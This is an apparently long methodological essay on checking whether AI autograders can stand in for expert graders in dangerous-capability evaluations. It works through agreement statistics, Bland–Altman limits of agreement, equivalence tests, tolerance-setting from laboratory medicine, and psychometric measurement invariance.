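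Suppose that on 100 plans the autograder comes closer on 12, the missing expert comes closer on 20, and they tie on 68. The autograder is then at least as good on 80% of plans and the expert on 88%, a shortfall of 8 percentage points. The test allows a shortfall of up to ε, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.2 when the human graders are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Because a small sample can show a small shortfall by chance, the evaluators must show that the true shortfall is below ε. In this example, a t-test with ε = 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the autograder counts as beating this expert. With ε = 0.1 the p-value is about 0.36, so it does not. To pass overall, the autograder must beat at least half of the experts after a correction for testing several of them.

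Calderon and colleagues justify the test's tolerance, ε, by the cost of human work. Experts are more expensive than crowd workers, so an autograder may fall further short of experts than of crowd workers. This makes sense for a research team labeling a dataset on a budget, but less sense near a capability threshold, where a biologist's hourly rate has no connection with the harm that a missed success could cause. Calderon and colleagues do suggest that in high-stakes fields an autograder should have to beat more than half of the experts.

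They tried the test on ten datasets with six language models, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some prompting method. Within one dataset, of skin lesion images, all the models tested passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An autograder for laboratory protocols might likewise match experts on whether a plan names the right materials but not on whether the steps would work.

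Experts on dangerous biology are scarce, so evaluators may not be able to get the same three to grade every plan. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a successor that needs at least three human grades per answer but lets different people grade different answers. The test repeatedly draws a sample of answers with three human grades each, replaces one of the three with the autograder's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, it tolerates a 10% increase in the experts' disagreement, which is 1 minus their alpha. Alpha may therefore fall by 0.02 if the experts' alpha is 0.80, or by 0.06 if it is 0.40.

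Across 18 language models and 20 datasets, an autograder passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. In 49 of the 71, the autograder's grades raised the panel's agreement. The strongest evidence for the approach comes from a set of images with known correct labels, where agreement with people was a good guide to accuracy. The human annotators averaged 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

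### When the experts are unreliable

The most obvious objection is that this standard is too easy to meet when experts disagree widely. In the study of AI-written medical research plans, the experts' ICC was negative, so an autograder could have matched their level of agreement by assigning scores at random.

In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a grader that chose labels at random never passed their test when human alpha was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. They therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. That minimum prevents the worst mistakes, but an alpha of 0.2 is far too low for experts who decide whether a model can help make a weapon. Calderon and colleagues warn that somebody could deliberately choose weak annotators to make a language model look good. They ask researchers to publish the human agreement and, if it is low, to use an ε below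 0.1 and grade more answers.

Evaluators can also make this test stricter by preparing the experts better. The annotators in *Judge's Verdict* studied model examples and then completed a pilot phase of 350 tasks, in which they needed 80% accuracy to continue. Their kappa of 0.801 partly reflects that training. If a developer gave its human graders a vague rubric and no practice, their kappa would probably be lower, which would make the test easier for its autograder to pass.

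Training doesn't help when the experts agree on a wrong answer. If the experts and the autograder all approve a protocol that would fail in the laboratory, they agree perfectly. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that people and the autograder share. A supporter of the view can fairly reply that the test was only meant to show whether an autograder can replace an expert, and that somebody else has to check whether the experts are right. But then passing the test doesn't show whether the capability is real.

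### Errors in one direction

An autograder can disagree with experts as often as they disagree with each other and still shift a model's score. In the rare-success example, each grader passed 10 plans that the other failed, so both measured a success rate of 7.5%. Suppose instead that the autograder passes all 20 disputed plans and the expert fails them. Percent agreement is still 90%, and kappa is 0.30, slightly higher than before. But the model's success rate is now 2.5% according to the expert and 12.5% according to the autograder. If the expert passed all 20 and the autograder failed them, kappa would again be 0.30, and the autograder would have missed 20 of the 25 plans that the expert passed.

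This happened in *Eudaimonia*, which tested two autograders besides its main one, Claude-Opus-4.6. On the first set of 90 responses, Claude-Opus-4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro each agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.72, so they were equally good by the standard of the first view. But on the full benchmark, Gemini-3.1-Pro was more lenient than Claude-Opus-4.6 on 24 of 29 model configurations, by up to 10.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4, which agreed with the annotators less often, was stricter than Claude-Opus-4.6 on all 29. It found violations in 41.2% of checks on Claude-Opus-5.5, while Claude-Opus-4.6 found them in 28.5%. All three autograders ranked the models in almost the same order, but a rule that limited the violation rate could have approved a model under one autograder and rejected it under another.

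Evaluators can deal with this by counting the disagreements in each direction as well as the total. They could also apply the same standard to bias, and require the autograder's average score to differ from an expert's by no more than two experts' averages differ from each other. That limit may still be too generous, because when several experts share the grading, their strictness and leniency partly cancel out, but an autograder that grades every plan applies the same bias to all of them.

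### Agreement with a consensus

Researchers often measure how well an autograder agrees with the majority verdict of several experts, then compare that with how well individual experts agree with each other. This comparison favours the autograder, because a majority makes fewer random errors than one person.

Suppose each expert judges 80% of plans correctly and their errors are independent. Two experts then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of plans. The majority of three experts is right about 90% of the time, so an autograder that is also right on 80% of plans agrees with that majority on about 74%. It seems 6 points better than the experts, although it is only as good as each of them. An autograder that is right on only 75% of plans would still agree with the majority on about 70% and appear better than the experts.

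Huang, Liu and colleagues report the autograder's kappas with the majority of five experts, but their human range comes from pairs of experts, so the two are not directly comparable. They also report the autograder's kappa with each expert separately, which is a fairer comparison and ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across the three grading tasks. The alternative annotator test avoids the problem by comparing both the autograder and an excluded expert with the same remaining experts.

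A consensus can also hide an important disagreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for grades in categories, an autograder gets the best possible score on their measure by always predicting the majority verdict. If two biologists pass a plan and a third, who has done the procedure, sees that it would kill the cells, the autograder scores highest by agreeing with the two. Omar and colleagues found a similar problem in ratings of chatbot safety by people from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four language models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed within every group. Evaluators could run the same check on experts with different kinds of experience if each group supplies at least three grades per plan.

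### Answers near the threshold

Most graders agree about a plan that is nonsense or plainly excellent. An autograder that does badly on difficult plans can therefore look as good as an expert if the sample is full of easy ones. Suppose 160 of 200 plans are clear-cut, and the autograder and a second expert each agree with the first expert on 98% of them. On the other 40, which lie close to the pass mark, the second expert agrees with the first 75% of the time and the autograder only 55%. Across all 200 plans, the second expert agrees with the first 93.4% of the time and the autograder 89.4%. The gap is 20 points on the plans that could decide whether a model crosses the threshold, but only 4 points overall, which looks tolerable.

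An average over different kinds of judgment can hide a gap in the same way. In the second study in *Eudaimonia*, the main autograder agreed with annotators on 82.2% of all comparisons, while annotators agreed with each other on 86.7%. For fabricated personal information, the autograder's agreement with annotators was slightly higher than their agreement with each other (97.5% against 95%). For flattery, it was lower (70% against 90%). The figures for each kind of behaviour are rough because they cover only 20 responses, but all three autograders fell at least 20 points short of the annotators' agreement on flattery.

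Evaluators can address this by choosing the sample with the pass mark in mind. Huang, Liu and colleagues drew their 135 validation items for each grading task evenly from the autograder's different scores, so that common cases would not outnumber borderline ones. On a five-level scale for how much of a hidden law a model had recovered, the autograder matched the experts exactly on only 66.7% of items, but was within one level on 98.5%. Whether a one-level error is harmless depends on the pass mark. With AISI's pass mark of 5 out of 10, a score of 4 instead of 5 turns a pass into a fail, while a score of 8 instead of 9 is still a pass. To apply the first view to such a test, evaluators should therefore have at least two experts grade a good number of plans that scored between about 3 and 7, and compare the autograder with them on those plans separately.

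## Second view: two methods agree if their differences stay within a limit set in advance

Under the second view, evaluators judge an autograder by how far its scores are from experts' scores, rather than by how often it disagrees with experts, as in the first view. Before comparing two methods, they decide how large a difference would be harmless in practice. The methods agree if nearly all the differences between them are smaller than that.

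This approach comes from medicine, where researchers use it to decide whether a new instrument can replace an old one. *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis* (Gerke, 2020) reports more than 34,000 citations of Bland and Altman's 1986 paper. Neither the EU's Code nor OpenAI's framework applies the approach to dangerous capabilities, though some AI researchers use related methods for other comparisons.

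Statistics can show how far two blood pressure monitors differ, but not how much difference is acceptable. Bland, in *Interpreting the limits of agreement*, calls that choice "a clinical decision, not a statistical one".

### From a plot to a range

For each subject, evaluators first subtract one method's result from the other's and plot the difference against the average of the two. Bland and Altman use the average because it is the best available estimate of the true value. Plotting the difference against only one method's results would create a false trend, because a random error in that method affects both axes. The plot may show that the difference grows with the score, or that one subject accounts for most of the disagreement.

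If there is no such pattern, two numbers summarise the differences: their average d, which is the bias, and their standard deviation s, which measures the scatter. The limits of agreement are:

d ± 1.96 × s

If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between these limits. The evaluators then check whether both limits lie within the tolerance.

For the two breathing meters, the limits ran from about −80 to 76 litres per minute, which Bland and Altman judged unacceptable. They also compared two devices that measure oxygen in the blood. Here the limits were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points, so they were confident that the new device could replace the old one.

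An ordinary significance test would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases. The oxygen devices had a small but statistically significant bias of 0.42 points, while the bias between the breathing meters was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Ten models and one autograder

Suppose experts and an autograder both score ten AI models on the protocol test. The autograder's scores are higher by 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 13, 14 and 15 points. The average difference is 8 points and the standard deviation is 5, so the limits of agreement are 8 ± 9.8, or −1.8 to 17.8. If the evaluators had set a tolerance of 10 points, the autograder would fail.

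Ten models are too few to estimate these limits precisely. Bland and Altman give the standard error of each limit as about √(3s²/n), which is 2.7 points here. Multiplying by 2.26, the value from the t distribution for ten models, gives a 95% margin of about 6 points each way. The upper limit could therefore be from about 12 to 24 points.

Even this range is approximate. The true standard deviation could plausibly be as low as 3.4 or as high as 9.1, so the limits could be too narrow by more than they could be too wide. Shieh (2018), in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman's approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement*, criticises symmetric intervals for this kind of estimate and describes exact intervals.

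Francq, Berger and Boachie (2020), in *To tolerate or to agree*, consider it confusing to put intervals around limits that already form an interval. They recommend a prediction interval, which is the range expected to contain the next difference:

d ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For the ten models, this gives an interval of −3.9 to 19.9, which is wider than the limits of agreement because it allows for errors in both d and s. In simulations, Francq and colleagues found that the original limits contain too few future differences when samples are small. With ten models, they contain about 91% on average instead of 95%.

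Half the time, a prediction interval will still contain less than 95% of the differences. Evaluators who want more assurance can use a tolerance interval (a statistical term that doesn't refer to the evaluators' own limit). A tolerance interval with an 80% chance of containing at least 95% of all differences would run from about −5.3 to 21.3.

### The same data in an equivalence test

Some researchers ask only whether the *average* difference is small enough. They usually test this with two one-sided tests (TOST). As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains, TOST assumes that two conditions differ by at least some margin, and researchers need evidence to reject that assumption. A conventional test assumes no difference, so it can fail to find one just because the study is small.

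The first test checks whether the data rule out a bias at or below the negative margin, and the second checks whether they rule out a bias at or above the positive margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the methods count as equivalent. This is the same as requiring a 90% confidence interval for the bias to lie entirely between the two margins.

For the ten models, the standard error of the bias is 5/√10, or 1.6 points. The 90% interval is 8 ± 1.83 × 1.6, or about 5.1 to 10.9, so the autograder fails with a margin of 10 points and passes with a margin of 12. But the two methods differed by more than 12 points on three of the ten models, and would do so on about one in five future models.

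Both answers are correct, because the interval of 5.1 to 10.9 is for the average difference, not the difference on any single model. With 100 models and the same average and scatter, the interval would shrink to about 7.2 to 8.8, so the autograder would pass even with a margin of 10. The limits of agreement would stay at −1.8 to 17.8, because testing more models estimates the average more precisely but doesn't bring the autograder closer to the experts on any one model.

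| What evaluators want to know | Range in points | Smallest whole-number tolerance it meets |
|---|---|---|
| The average difference (90% interval) | 5.1 to 10.9 | 11 |
| Where about 95% of differences lie | −1.8 to 17.8 | 18 |
| Where the next model's difference will lie | −3.9 to 19.9 | 20 |
| Where at least 95% of differences lie, with 80% confidence | −5.3 to 21.3 | 22 |
| The limits of agreement, including their uncertainty | −8.0 to 24.0 | 24 |

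A developer could report any of these rows as a test of agreement. "The methods agree within 12 points" is true of the average but badly misleading about individual models, so anyone setting a tolerance also needs to specify what has to fall within it.

MedCalc's *Bland–Altman Plot*, a guide from a statistical software maker, uses the strictest row. Its example is a potassium test with a tolerance of 0.5 mmol/L. The upper limit of agreement is 0.45, but its confidence interval extends to 0.52, so the test fails. Gerke also describes equivalence tests that apply to the limits of agreement. Like TOST, these tests place the burden of proof on the claim of agreement, and they also take individual differences into account.

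It is enough for the two methods' averages to be equivalent if the goal is to track the average capability of many models over time. A release decision concerns a single model, so it needs one of the wider ranges.

### Experts and an autograder on 23 models

Real comparisons that use the AI model as the unit of analysis are rare, because experts must grade the full test for every model. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) reports one, in which 23 models took a mock version of the final exam for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. A certified grader and GPT-4.1 each scored the same 43 essay answers from every model.

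Shetty and colleagues did not calculate limits of agreement, but readers can do so from the published scores. The expert's scores were higher by 5.2 points on average (the paper gives 5.6, which does not match its figures for individual models), and the standard deviation of the differences was 4.3. The limits therefore run from −3.2 to 13.6, and each is uncertain by about 3 points. The largest difference, 14.1 points, was on GPT-4.1's own answers, which it scored lower than the expert did.

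An equivalence test would give a more favourable result. The 90% interval for the bias is 3.7 to 6.7 points, so the two graders would count as equivalent with a margin of 7 points.

The paper uses 65% as the pass mark for the whole exam. If that mark applied to the essays alone, five of the 23 models would pass under the expert and fail under the autograder. Adding 5.2 points to every autograder score would not reduce the number of conflicts, because three of the five would still fail and two other models that the expert failed would now pass. The remaining conflicts come from the scatter, which the average difference doesn't show.

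The gap was also larger among the lower-scoring models, where it mattered more. For the seven models whose two scores averaged between 60 and 65, the expert's score was 7.5 points higher on average, with differences ranging from −0.7 to 14.1. For the five models with an average above 75, it was only 2.4 points higher on average. These groups are small, but the pattern is a reason to look at the plot before relying on one bias for all models.

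### Complications when the scores are percentages

Differences between the two methods are often smaller near the ends of the scale, because a percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100. In the ten-model example, the autograder could score a model up to 17.8 points higher than the experts, but if the experts give a model 95, the autograder can score it at most 5 points higher. A sample that includes many very weak models can therefore have narrow limits of agreement even if the autograder is unreliable around a cut-off of 60.

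One solution is to convert the scores into odds. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 58% means odds of about 1.38 to 1. Multiplying the odds at 90% by the same factor gives 92.6%, so an 8-point gap in the middle of the scale corresponds to a 2.6-point gap near the top. But odds are undefined for a perfect score, and evaluators would have to express the tolerance as a ratio of odds, which few people can interpret. For this reason, Bland and Altman recommend no transformation except the logarithm. It is often simpler to include enough models with scores near the cut-off and calculate the limits for them separately.

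### Bias that grows with the score

An autograder that gives credit for confident, detailed writing may inflate the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. The bias then grows with the score, so the average bias will be too high for some models and too low for others.

Bland and Altman dealt with a related problem in measurements of how fast heart muscle shortens, where the scatter increased with the size of the measurement. Taking logarithms let them express the limits as ratios. About 95% of the time, one method's result was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other's.

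For more complicated patterns, they proposed a regression method in a longer paper in 1999, and MedCalc's guide describes it. Evaluators first fit a line that predicts the difference from the average score A:

expected difference = b₀ + b₁ × A

They then fit a second line, c₀ + c₁ × A, to the sizes of the remaining errors, ignoring their signs. The limits at score A are:

b₀ + b₁ × A ± 2.46 × (c₀ + c₁ × A)

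The factor is 2.46 and not 1.96 because the average size of a normally distributed error is smaller than its standard deviation.

Suppose the bias is 2 + 0.15 × A, where A is the average score, and the remaining errors average 3 points in absolute size at every score. At an average score of 40, the bias is 8 points, as in the ten-model example. At 20 it is 5 points, with limits of agreement of −2.4 and 12.4. At 60 it is 11 points, with limits of 3.6 and 18.4. With a tolerance of 15 points, the autograder would be accepted for weak models but rejected at the cut-off.

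The bias can also depend on the content. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared three language models with university instructors. One of the models, DeepSeek, graded answers on software architecture too strictly but was slightly lenient on another programming topic. Changing the mix of questions could therefore change the bias even with the same autograder.

### Models from the same family

The formulas assume that each model provides independent evidence. But models from one developer often share training data and a writing style, so an autograder that is biased toward one may be biased toward them all. Of the 23 models in the finance study, six came from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Meta.

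If the ten models in the invented example came from two developers, five from each, and the differences within each family had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information about the bias as 3.3 unrelated models (10 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). The 90% interval would widen from 5.1–10.9 to roughly 3–13, so the autograder would no longer pass with a margin of 12. Even this interval is optimistic, because two families provide little evidence of how the autograder would treat a third.

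Medical researchers have a similar problem when they take several readings from each patient. *Application of Mixed Effects Limits of Agreement* uses a statistical model that allows for several sources of variability to compare devices that measure breathing rate. Evaluators of AI models could treat the developer as one of these sources, but they would need models from more than a handful of developers to estimate its effect.

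### Separating disagreement from noise

Evaluators have to repeat both measurements to find out how much of the scatter comes from each method's own noise. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points when the autograder regrades the same answers, and 2 points when the experts do. Noise then accounts for 3² + 2² = 13 of the total variance of 25. The other 12, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, comes from real disagreement between the methods about particular models.

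If the evaluators averaged enough repeated gradings to remove nearly all the noise, the limits would narrow from −1.8 and 17.8 to about 1.2 and 14.8. More repetition would not narrow them further, because the autograder and the experts would still disagree about the same models.

A validation study should therefore use as many repeats as the real test will. Bland and Altman had two readings from each breathing meter. Averaging each pair reduced the standard deviation of the differences between meters from 38.8 to 33.2, which would be too low for a patient who blows only once. They corrected it to 37.7 by adding back part of the variation between repeat readings. Similarly, limits based on the median of ten autograder scores, as in AISI's method, would be too narrow for a quick test that grades each plan once.

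Evaluators also have to decide what to repeat. If two graders score the same answers, luck in how the model answered affects both scores and mostly cancels out when they are compared. If two different tests each collect new answers, that luck adds to the difference between their scores. Evaluators have to run the model again to measure it, because regrading the old answers would not reveal it.

### Where laboratory medicine gets its limits

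None of these calculations produces the tolerance. Medical laboratories had the same problem, and in 2014 the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine held a conference in Milan to agree on how to set tolerances. The resulting scheme, often called the Milan hierarchy, has three possible bases for a tolerance.

The first is the effect on patients' outcomes. Researchers study, or more often simulate, how measurement errors would change treatment and how those changes would affect patients. This approach suits tests with a direct role in a treatment decision, such as the blood test doctors use to monitor diabetes over several months. Other tests often affect outcomes too indirectly for it to work.

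The second basis is biological variation. A healthy person's sodium level changes slightly from day to day, so a laboratory gains little by making its random error much smaller than those changes. A common rule limits the error to half the normal variation within one person. The total variation is then about 12% larger than it would be with a perfect instrument (√(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12).

The third is the state of the art, meaning what the best available methods can achieve. Laboratories can nearly always find this out, but it may not be good enough for patients.

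For AI, the first basis would require evidence on how much a difference in score changes what people can do. Suppose uplift trials found that 10% of novices completed a laboratory task with a model that scored 50 on the protocol test, and 14% did with a model that scored 60. A 5-point difference in score would then correspond to a difference of about 2 percentage points in the completion rate, and a regulator could decide whether that matters. Two models are too few to establish this relationship with confidence, and each further trial might take weeks.

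The second basis would be easier to apply. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points across equally reasonable prompts, evaluators could require the autograder's random error to stay below 2 points. But this limit would be unrelated to harm, and a badly designed test with very unstable scores would get a looser limit. The first view is closest to the third basis, because its standard is the agreement that experts currently achieve.

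### A numerical limit for glucose meters

ISO 15197, the international standard for home blood sugar meters, sets a limit that regulators and manufacturers can use directly. Under the 2013 version, at least 95% of a meter's readings must be close to those of a laboratory reference method, meaning within 15 mg/dL for glucose below 100 mg/dL and within 15% at 100 mg/dL or above. The 2003 version allowed 20% at higher glucose levels. A second requirement uses an error grid, a chart that sorts errors by how dangerous the resulting treatment would be.

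The standard allows larger errors for larger measurements and sets the share of readings that may fall outside the limit. It also does not assume a normal distribution, because testers only have to count the readings inside the limit.

Counting needs a large sample, though. Suppose an AI standard also required 95% of models to fall within a tolerance. An autograder that met the tolerance on only 80% of models would have an 11% chance of meeting it on all of the first ten tested (0.8¹⁰). To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of models meet the tolerance, evaluators would need to test 59 models with no failures. The glucose standard requires tests on at least 100 people, and a manufacturer can recruit that many far more easily than an AI evaluator can find 100 comparable models.

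People use glucose meter readings to choose an insulin dose, and doctors know roughly what a wrong dose does. A score on a protocol test has no such direct connection to an action or an injury.

### How AI researchers choose their margins

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, used the Bland–Altman method on university exams. He graded 20 handwritten papers himself and compared his marks with Claude's. Claude's marks, out of 20, were 0.68 higher on average. The limits of agreement ran from 0.66 marks lower to 2.01 higher, so Claude could raise a student's mark by about a tenth of the total. The correlation was 0.97. AlGhamdi concluded that AI could help instructors with some kinds of question but should not replace their judgment in borderline cases.

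The unit in that study was the exam paper. If AI evaluators used a single plan as their unit, they could easily collect hundreds of graded plans from three models and get precise limits, but they would still have evidence about only three models. Many of the errors on single plans would cancel out in a model's average score, but an error caused by the model's style would not.

Equivalence tests are easier to find in AI research than limits of agreement, and their margins vary widely:

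- *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used 2 percentage points for comparisons on a law school admission test. It applied the margin to a set of 1,037 questions but not to an official test of 77, on which a single question is worth 1.3 points.
- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* used 3 points out of 100. This was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores, and less than the usual disagreement between human annotators.
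- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to compare eight models that it had placed in one group, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points.
- *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used 10 points, the same tolerance that its designers had used to set the puzzles' difficulty. Four models had statistically detectable differences between the languages of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 models tested counted as equivalent.

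A gap of 4 points could therefore count as equivalence in two of these studies but not in the other two. The studies based their margins on the spread of the scores, the disagreement between annotators, the gap between groups or the design of the benchmark. Those reasons are adequate for choosing a model or comparing languages. But none of the margins is based on what a difference would allow someone to do, which is what a capability threshold is about.

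*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows how a margin can be too wide for its purpose. The study looked for an effect of at least 5 percentage points and tested equivalence with a margin of 5 points. As the paper acknowledges, finding equivalence therefore did not rule out an effect right at that threshold. The test also used averages from only three runs. A developer's margin would likewise be too wide if the developer considered a 5-point increase in biological capability important but accepted any autograder within 5 points of the experts.

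A strict margin requires a large test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines how many questions it takes to show that a compressed model performs like the original. The number depends on how often the two models get different results on the same question, not on how hard the questions are. If they differ on 10% of questions and have equal scores, about 680 questions are enough to bring the 90% interval within ±2 points. If their scores differ by 1 point, it takes about 2,700. As the score difference approaches the margin, the number needed grows without bound.

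### Choosing the limit after seeing the data

Fixing the limit in advance prevents evaluators from choosing one that their preferred method meets. This matters for a developer, which could save weeks of expert work if its autograder passes.

Even in medicine, researchers often skip the step of setting limits in advance. Gerke reviewed seven lists of what a Bland–Altman study should report and found broad consensus that acceptable limits should be set beforehand. But he admits that nobody did this in his own worked example, which compared measurements of part of the heart. The research team saw limits of about ±2.4 cm² and only then had to judge whether they were acceptable. He also easily found recent studies with as few as 6, 12 or 14 subjects and no confidence intervals for the limits.

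Sometimes there is no outside standard to adopt. *Acceptability Limits for Inter-instrument Variability in Viral Serological Tests* compared two laboratory instruments for which no industry limit existed, derived a limit of 5% from its own results, and said that other laboratories should validate it before using it more widely. This is a sensible way to propose a limit for the next study, but weak evidence that the two instruments agree.

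Several of the AI studies report results for more than one margin. *Response drift* used a main margin of 5 points and also reported results for 3 and 7, while the translation study used a main margin of 3 and also reported results for 5 and 7. Readers who disagree with the main margin can then see whether the conclusion depends on it. But a release decision still requires choosing one margin, and reporting several does not prevent a developer from choosing the most convenient.

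A developer could publish its tolerance in its safety framework before testing a new model, along with the range that has to fit inside it and the number of models in the comparison. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had kept to its own rule. They could also object to the tolerance before the developer had results to defend.

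## Third view: scores can be compared only if both methods measure the same thing

Evaluators who set a tolerance of 10 points assume that a point means the same thing under both methods. On the third view, they have to show this before they can use any limit to judge whether two methods agree. Otherwise a small gap may be luck, because two methods can agree on today's models and disagree on the next one. A large gap may only reflect a difference in scale, as when two thermometers show the same temperature as 40 in Celsius and 104 in Fahrenheit.

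This view comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, where researchers check that a questionnaire works the same way in two countries before they compare the countries' scores. Its clearest advocates in AI are Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025. They argue that evaluators cannot interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's until they have shown that the test measures the same trait in both. The argument applies directly to human baselines, because comparing a model's score with the virologists' average means little unless the same knowledge produces both.

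### What measurement invariance requires

The condition that Sühr and colleagues want evaluators to test is measurement invariance. The psychometrician William Meredith defined it in 1993. A test score X is invariant if, for every group g and every level of ability y:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of scores and ξ is the ability behind them. If a test-taker's ability is known, knowing their group therefore doesn't help predict their score. Groups may still differ in ability, and so in average score. Meredith wrote about groups of people, but evaluators comparing methods can substitute the method for the group. A model of a given ability should then have the same distribution of scores under either method.

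Nobody can observe ability directly, so psychometricians infer it from how answers to many questions vary together. They usually assume a factor model:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score when ability is zero, so a lenient grader has a high intercept. The loading is how many points the score rises for each unit of ability.

Researchers test invariance one level at a time, and each level requires one more part of the model to be the same in both groups. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of job strain, describes the first three levels, and *The relevance of basic psychological needs and subject interest as explanatory variables*, on student dropout, adds the fourth. The right-hand column applies all four to AI evaluation.

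| Level | What must be the same | What evaluators may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which ability | The general structure, but no numbers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Gains, such as the rise from one model to the next |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores, such as a model's score and a human baseline |
| Strict | Also the amount of random error | The scatter of scores as well as their averages |

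Autograder P, which always scored 15 points higher than the experts, had the right loading but the wrong intercept. It could measure how much a new model had improved, but not whether the model had reached a cut-off set on the experts' scale, because that requires scalar invariance.

### Agreement in the middle of the range

Differences in the loadings are harder to notice. Suppose method A gives a model a score of 20 + 10 × ability, while method B gives it 10 + 14 × ability.

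| Ability | Method A | Method B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| 2.5 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| 4 | 60 | 66 | +6 |

Both methods always rank models in the same order, and their correlation is 1. If evaluators compare them only on models with abilities between 2 and 3, the two scores never differ by more than 2 points, so the methods pass even a strict tolerance of 3. But suppose a model needs stronger safeguards if it scores 60 or more. A model with an ability of 3.8 gets 58 from method A and 63 from method B, so whether it needs them depends on the method.

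A supporter of the second view could correctly reply that a Bland–Altman plot would reveal this pattern if the sample included both weak and strong models, because the difference grows steadily with the average score. But if all the models had abilities between 2 and 3, the difference would change by only 4 points, which a little random scatter could hide.

A plot of past results would not help if the two methods also depended on different abilities. Suppose an autograder rewards fluent writing as well as sound biology. Its scores agree with the experts' as long as the more knowledgeable models are also the more fluent ones. If a developer then trains a model to write better without teaching it any biology, its autograder score rises while the experts' score stays the same. This is the best reason to ask what produces the scores as well as how far apart they are.

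### Testing one question at a time

Invariance can fail because of a few questions. In psychometrics, a question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes such questions as a common source of unfair tests.

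The same check works on a grading rubric. AISI's autograder often accepted a generic vector in the petunia plans where the rubric required a named one. Suppose evaluators take plans of equal overall quality and find that the experts award the vector criterion to 30% of them and the autograder to 70%. The autograder's odds of awarding it are 5.4 times as high ((0.7/0.3) / (0.3/0.7)). To use plans of every quality at once, evaluators can fit a logistic regression:

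log-odds of passing the criterion = b₀ + b₁ × overall quality + b₂ × grader

If b₂ is clearly different from zero, the two graders apply the criterion differently. The evaluators can then rewrite or drop the criterion and keep the rest of the rubric.

Tests of AI models contain such questions too. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 language models a mathematics benchmark in 11 languages and a general knowledge benchmark in seven. They assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). If a question's difficulty rises by 1, a model's chance of answering it correctly falls from, for example, 50% to 27%. To put two languages on a common scale, they used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then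 tested whether each remaining question became easier or harder than in English. They traced the differences between languages to particular questions that shifted in translation rather than to an effect of the language as a whole.

Dhar and colleagues also estimated how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, which corresponds to the loading in the factor model. This sharpness was much less consistent across languages than difficulty was. On a scale where 1 means that all languages rank the questions identically and 0 means no agreement, difficulty reached 0.54 on the mathematics benchmark and sharpness only about 0.19.

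An anchor method cannot detect a shift that affects every question equally, because the anchors shift too. If autograder P's 15 extra points came evenly from all the criteria, and evaluators matched plans by each grader's own total, no single criterion would look wrong, so evaluators still have to compare overall scores.

### Does the capability or the method explain the scores?

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to find out whether tests measure what their names suggest. Researchers measure each of several traits by each of several methods and arrange the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly, and more strongly than measures of different traits, even when those share a method.

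Suppose evaluators test many models on two capabilities, planning protocols and finding software vulnerabilities. They test each capability with a multiple-choice quiz and with long answers that an autograder scores. Scores on the two protocol tests have a correlation of 0.5, while scores on the two autograded tests have a correlation of 0.8. The scores then reflect the test method more than the capability the evaluators meant to measure.

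Real benchmarks show a similar pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated how well a shared concept and a shared answer format each predicted that two benchmarks would rank models similarly. The effect of format was twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, its effect rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity. The rankings from one widely reported benchmark of social bias were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

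Desai and colleagues' design had gaps because the 48 benchmarks were not built to cover every concept in every format. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make tests of quite different capabilities correlate. They caution that two safety benchmarks may disagree because "safety" covers several things rather than because either is badly made. Even so, a developer whose quick quiz and long-form test share an autograder should be wary of treating agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

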